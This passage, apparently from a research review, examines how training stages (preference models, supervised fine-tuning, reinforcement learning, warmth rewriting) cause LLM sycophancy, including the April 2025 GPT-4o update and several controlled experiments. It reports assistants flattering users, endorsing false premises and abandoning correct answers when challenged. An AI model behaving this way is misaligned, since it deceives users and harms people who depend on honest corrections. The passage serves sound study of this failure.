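*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports a similar contrast with a different preference model, Starling-RM, which learned from AI-generated preferences. Feedback sycophancy clearly fell as Papadatos and Freedman used Starling-RM to select from more answers, and rose slightly when they used it for reinforcement learning. They saw the drop as contradicting Sharma and colleagues, and suggested that Starling-RM may not favour sycophancy because it didn't learn directly from human choices. But they noted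 that the AI model that generated the preferences was itself prone to sycophancy, which weakens this explanation.

None of these reinforcement-learning results isolates the effect of a preference for agreement. Isolating it would require training the same assistant twice, on the same prompts, with rewards that differ only in how they score agreement. Sharma and colleagues make the weaker claim that the preference model did not strongly penalise sycophancy, since training should otherwise have removed it. They also found sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

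### Sycophancy from other stages of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined these earlier stages in open models, whose developers release a copy after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, generally increased sycophancy the most. Preference training increased it modestly or not at all.

In OLMo 3, one of these models, most of the measured increase in sycophancy came from stages other than preference training. On a test of whether models give in to incorrect objections, supervised fine-tuning added 8.0 points and direct preference optimisation added 2.2. The largest increase, 11.7 points, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning. Raters' preference for agreement can't directly explain that increase, because this stage rewards answers for passing automatic checks, such as having the correct solution to a mathematics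 problem.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports almost the opposite for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after direct preference optimisation, then stayed stable during the final stage of training. The two papers used different questions and scored the answers differently.

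*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that such conflicting findings arise partly from how sycophancy is measured. How often a model changes its answer depends on how far the user's claim moves it and how firmly it held the answer before. Training after the initial stage changes firmness far more than it changes the claim's influence. A model can therefore give in more often after training because it has become less certain, without having learned to favour agreement.

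Even where preference training increases sycophancy, human raters may not be responsible. OLMo 3's preference data include pairs judged by a GPT model and pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers come from different models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* trained a new model on each part. The GPT-judged pairs produced less than half of the full dataset's increase in sycophancy, while the other pairs produced a larger increase than the full dataset did. The ratio between the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers predicted how sycophantic the trained model became. An assistant can apparently pick up sycophancy from the model whose answers it learns to imitate, even if nobody chose those answers for agreeing with the user.

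## Cases in which the training signal was changed

To isolate the effect of a reward, researchers need to compare assistants whose training differs only in that reward. OpenAI changed the reward for ChatGPT in April 2025, but made other changes at the same time. Later experiments had better controls, but their rewards came from language models or from rules about which model wrote an answer, not from people's choices.

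### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the updated model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much focus on short-term feedback. A later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

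OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

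Adding a new training signal can push an assistant towards agreement even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.4 above an agreeing answer, the added feedback signal scores the agreeing answer 0.6 above the correction, and training uses a weighted average of the two. With 20% of the weight on feedback, the correction still leads by 0.2. With 50%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.1, so training starts to favour it.

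OpenAI doesn't explain what its primary signal consisted of. It may have included human preferences, in which case one kind of human feedback was limiting sycophancy while another was increasing it. Thumbs ratings differ from preference data because the user rates a single answer to their own message. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer might have preferred a correction if they had seen one.

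OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The new model did well on standard evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users rate flattery highly, the behaviour that the new reward encourages will also score well in these tests.

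By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case suggests that a reward built from users' approval can make an assistant more sycophantic, but the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have caused the problem. The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it can't show which one mattered. Neither account includes an *ablation*, a test that removes one change at a time, or gives a rate of sycophancy before and after the update.

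Memory is a plausible alternative cause because it can affect answers without any change in the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user immediately before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

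### Twenty pairs of grading rubrics

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, many times from the same starting point, changing only the instructions to the judge that scored its answers.

The judge's instructions were 20 pairs of rubrics, each pair built around a value such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. One rubric in each pair emphasised the value, without mentioning sycophancy, and the other suppressed it in favour of its opposite. For example, under the emphasising rubric for supportiveness, the judge was to reward answers that validate the user's views and penalise those that challenge them. Under the suppressing rubric, it was to reward appropriate doubt and honest criticism.

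At each step, the model wrote eight answers to a prompt, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored each one from 1 to 5. The algorithm then compared each answer's reward, $r_i$, with those of the other answers to the same prompt:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers endorse a user's mistake and get the same score, that prompt does not train the model to correct people.

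After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested the models on messages designed to elicit sycophancy.

| Judge's instructions | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised (average of 20 models) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed (average of 20 models) | 36.93% |

The model trained with the emphasised rubric was more sycophantic than its counterpart in all 20 pairs, which would happen by chance about one time in a million. The average gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. It showed no sign of levelling off, so longer training might have widened it further.

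This is good evidence for the training link, since only the judge's instructions differed. But the effect is small given how blunt some instructions were. The rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and its gap was only 4 points. The largest gap, for supportiveness, was 6 points. Most of the suppressed rubrics also rewarded correction or criticism, so the average gap of 2.95 points is the effect of nearly reversing the incentive. Compared with a neutral judge, emphasising the value added about 2 points.

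The researchers started with 3,602 values observed in real conversations and used a language model to select those most likely to make a judge prefer sycophantic answers. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, some rubrics emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement, while others, including those for "realistic expectations" and "intellectual objectivity", lowered it. The experiment shows that a reward can raise or lower sycophancy, but not how often ordinary rewards raise it.

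It also provides no evidence about human raters, because the researchers took the prompts from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena but discarded the record of which answers people had chosen.

### Reversing the labels on preference pairs

A closer test of preference data is to train the same assistant on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports this experiment for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, using direct preference optimisation.

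In these pairs, Qwen3-32B, a fairly large open model, wrote every chosen answer, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Nobody had judged the answers. The researchers then measured how often the trained assistant abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

| Training | Abandoned a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12% |
| Larger model's answers chosen | 35% |
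| Smaller model's answers chosen | 0.6% |

The prompts, answers and algorithm were the same in the last two rows, so the labels caused the 34-point difference. An assistant that mostly ignored objections would also score close to zero, so the drop to 0.6% doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

Training on OLMo 3's full preference dataset raised the assistant's rate of sycophancy from 12% to 32%. This happened even though the chosen answers, which came from the larger model, did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 grade all the preference pairs, 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user. If only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% if only one endorsed a true premise.

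The researchers explain this through the reward implied by the training method. When one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best accounts for the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models would write the answer $y$. Training therefore moves the assistant towards whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, including habits that never appear in the pairs. This would explain why the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates predicts the assistant's. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

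Tülu 3, another open model, gave a similar result. Training on its original preference pairs, which a GPT model had judged, slightly reduced sycophancy. When the researchers kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write new answers, sycophancy more than doubled.

Removing suspicious pairs from OLMo 3's data reduced sycophancy slightly at best. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* used the assistant's internal activations to find the pairs that seemed most responsible. Deleting up to 60,000 of roughly 260,000 pairs failed to reduce sycophancy, although the same method had worked well against a different unwanted behaviour. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that removing 30,000 pairs identified by another detector reduced sycophancy only slightly.

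These results make it harder to predict an assistant's behaviour from the size of the agreement effect in its training data. Human choices could have a similar hidden influence. In this study, larger and more capable models were often more sycophantic. If raters choose these models' answers because the answers are better written or more informative, their choices could make an assistant more sycophantic even if the raters don't favour agreement. Chatbot Arena would be a good place to look for this effect, because the two answers in each pair usually come from different models.

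Testing whether raters' liking for agreement has its own effect would require training matched assistants on human choices, with and without that liking. Bharadwaj and colleagues came close with their counterfactual pairs, but they retrained preference models, not assistants. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) has a design that could be adapted: it trains one copy of a model on 1,000 pairs that favour disagreeing with mistaken users, trains a second on the same prompts with randomly shuffled labels, and leaves a third untrained. The shuffled copy shows how much of the effect comes from training of any kind. The pairs balance mistaken opinions with correct ones, so the model can't succeed by always disagreeing. But they come from trivia questions with known answers, so they don't represent raters' tastes.

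### Training for warmth without any preferences

Sycophancy can increase without preference data. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning or factual content. They then trained five models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, with no rejected answers, preference model or reward.

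The researchers tested each model before and after this training on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions of the questions, the user expressed an emotion or suggested a wrong answer.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
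| A mistaken belief | 11 points |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Only part of this increase is sycophancy. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 points higher even when the user stated no belief. The difference rose to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, so agreeing with the user added roughly 4 points.

A control experiment makes it unlikely that further training in general caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models performed about as well as the originals or better. The warm models' answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the 7.4-point effect only to 7.0. Except for the smallest model on one test, warmth training left scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics largely unchanged, so the models hadn't simply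 become less capable.

If raters reward a friendly tone, training on their preferences could therefore increase sycophancy indirectly, by making an assistant friendlier and, as a side effect, more likely to endorse mistakes. The evidence that raters prefer warmth is mixed. People favoured emotional validation in response to requests for personal advice, but Cheng and colleagues found that preferred answers were slightly less warm overall.

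### Sycophancy before preference training

The main rival explanation is that assistants learn most of their sycophancy before preference training. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were more sycophantic with or without preference training, and that more of it did not steadily increase sycophancy in their largest models. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning.

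Pretraining alone could produce some sycophancy. A model fresh from pretraining, called a *base model*, predicts how a text will continue, and a passage that expresses one political view is often followed by text that expresses the same view. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three base models on prompts in which users describe themselves and their beliefs, then ask a question about politics, philosophy or language research. All three agreed with the user about 72% of the time, where 50% would mean no tendency either way.

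The same paper tested the three models throughout later training, using this test and two others. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer, and the other measures *social sycophancy*, which includes validating users and accepting their assumptions. The table gives the change in percentage points at each stage.

| Test | Model | From base model to supervised fine-tuning | From supervised fine-tuning to preference training |
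|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 | −12.5 | −5.4 |
| | OLMo 3 | −17.9 | +3.3 |
| | Tülu 3 | −8.1 | −5.8 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | +20.4 | 0.0 |
| | OLMo 3 | +8.0 | +2.2 |
| | Tülu 3 | +12.7 | +7.2 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | +35.4 | −2.4 |
| | OLMo 3 | +31.0 | +4.0 |
| | Tülu 3 | +27.0 | −0.8 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was close to zero. The earlier stages produced much larger increases on the two tests that have no correct answers, although SmolLM3's figures there include an extra stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

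The paper also reports that every model's sycophancy score before preference training was already at least 92% of its score afterwards. This statistic can understate what preference training adds. Tülu 3 sided with users 84.8% of the time before preference training and 92.0% afterwards, a ratio of 92%. But measured from the neutral point of 50%, its tendency to agree rose from 34.8 points to 42.0, an increase of about a fifth.

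To investigate the cause, the researchers identified a pattern in each model's internal activations that accompanies agreement with the user, then measured how strongly the training examples activated it. In two of the three models, examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training activated the pattern about equally on average. Supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, so it exposed the models to the pattern more. But in all three models, chosen answers activated the pattern more than rejected ones, which suggests that preference training did reward something related to agreement. The researchers caution that these measurements alone don't establish what caused the behaviour.

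These results are strong evidence that preference training wasn't the main source of sycophancy in the three models. They are much weaker evidence about human raters, who made few, if any, of the choices in the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. All three models are also small (3 to 8 billion parameters).

Human preferences may also have influenced the earlier stages. Much of the text for supervised fine-tuning came from leading commercial models already trained on preferences, and the researchers could not check whether those models passed on sycophancy they had learned from raters. Imitation can pass on at least some of it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, though less than half as much as direct preference optimisation did.
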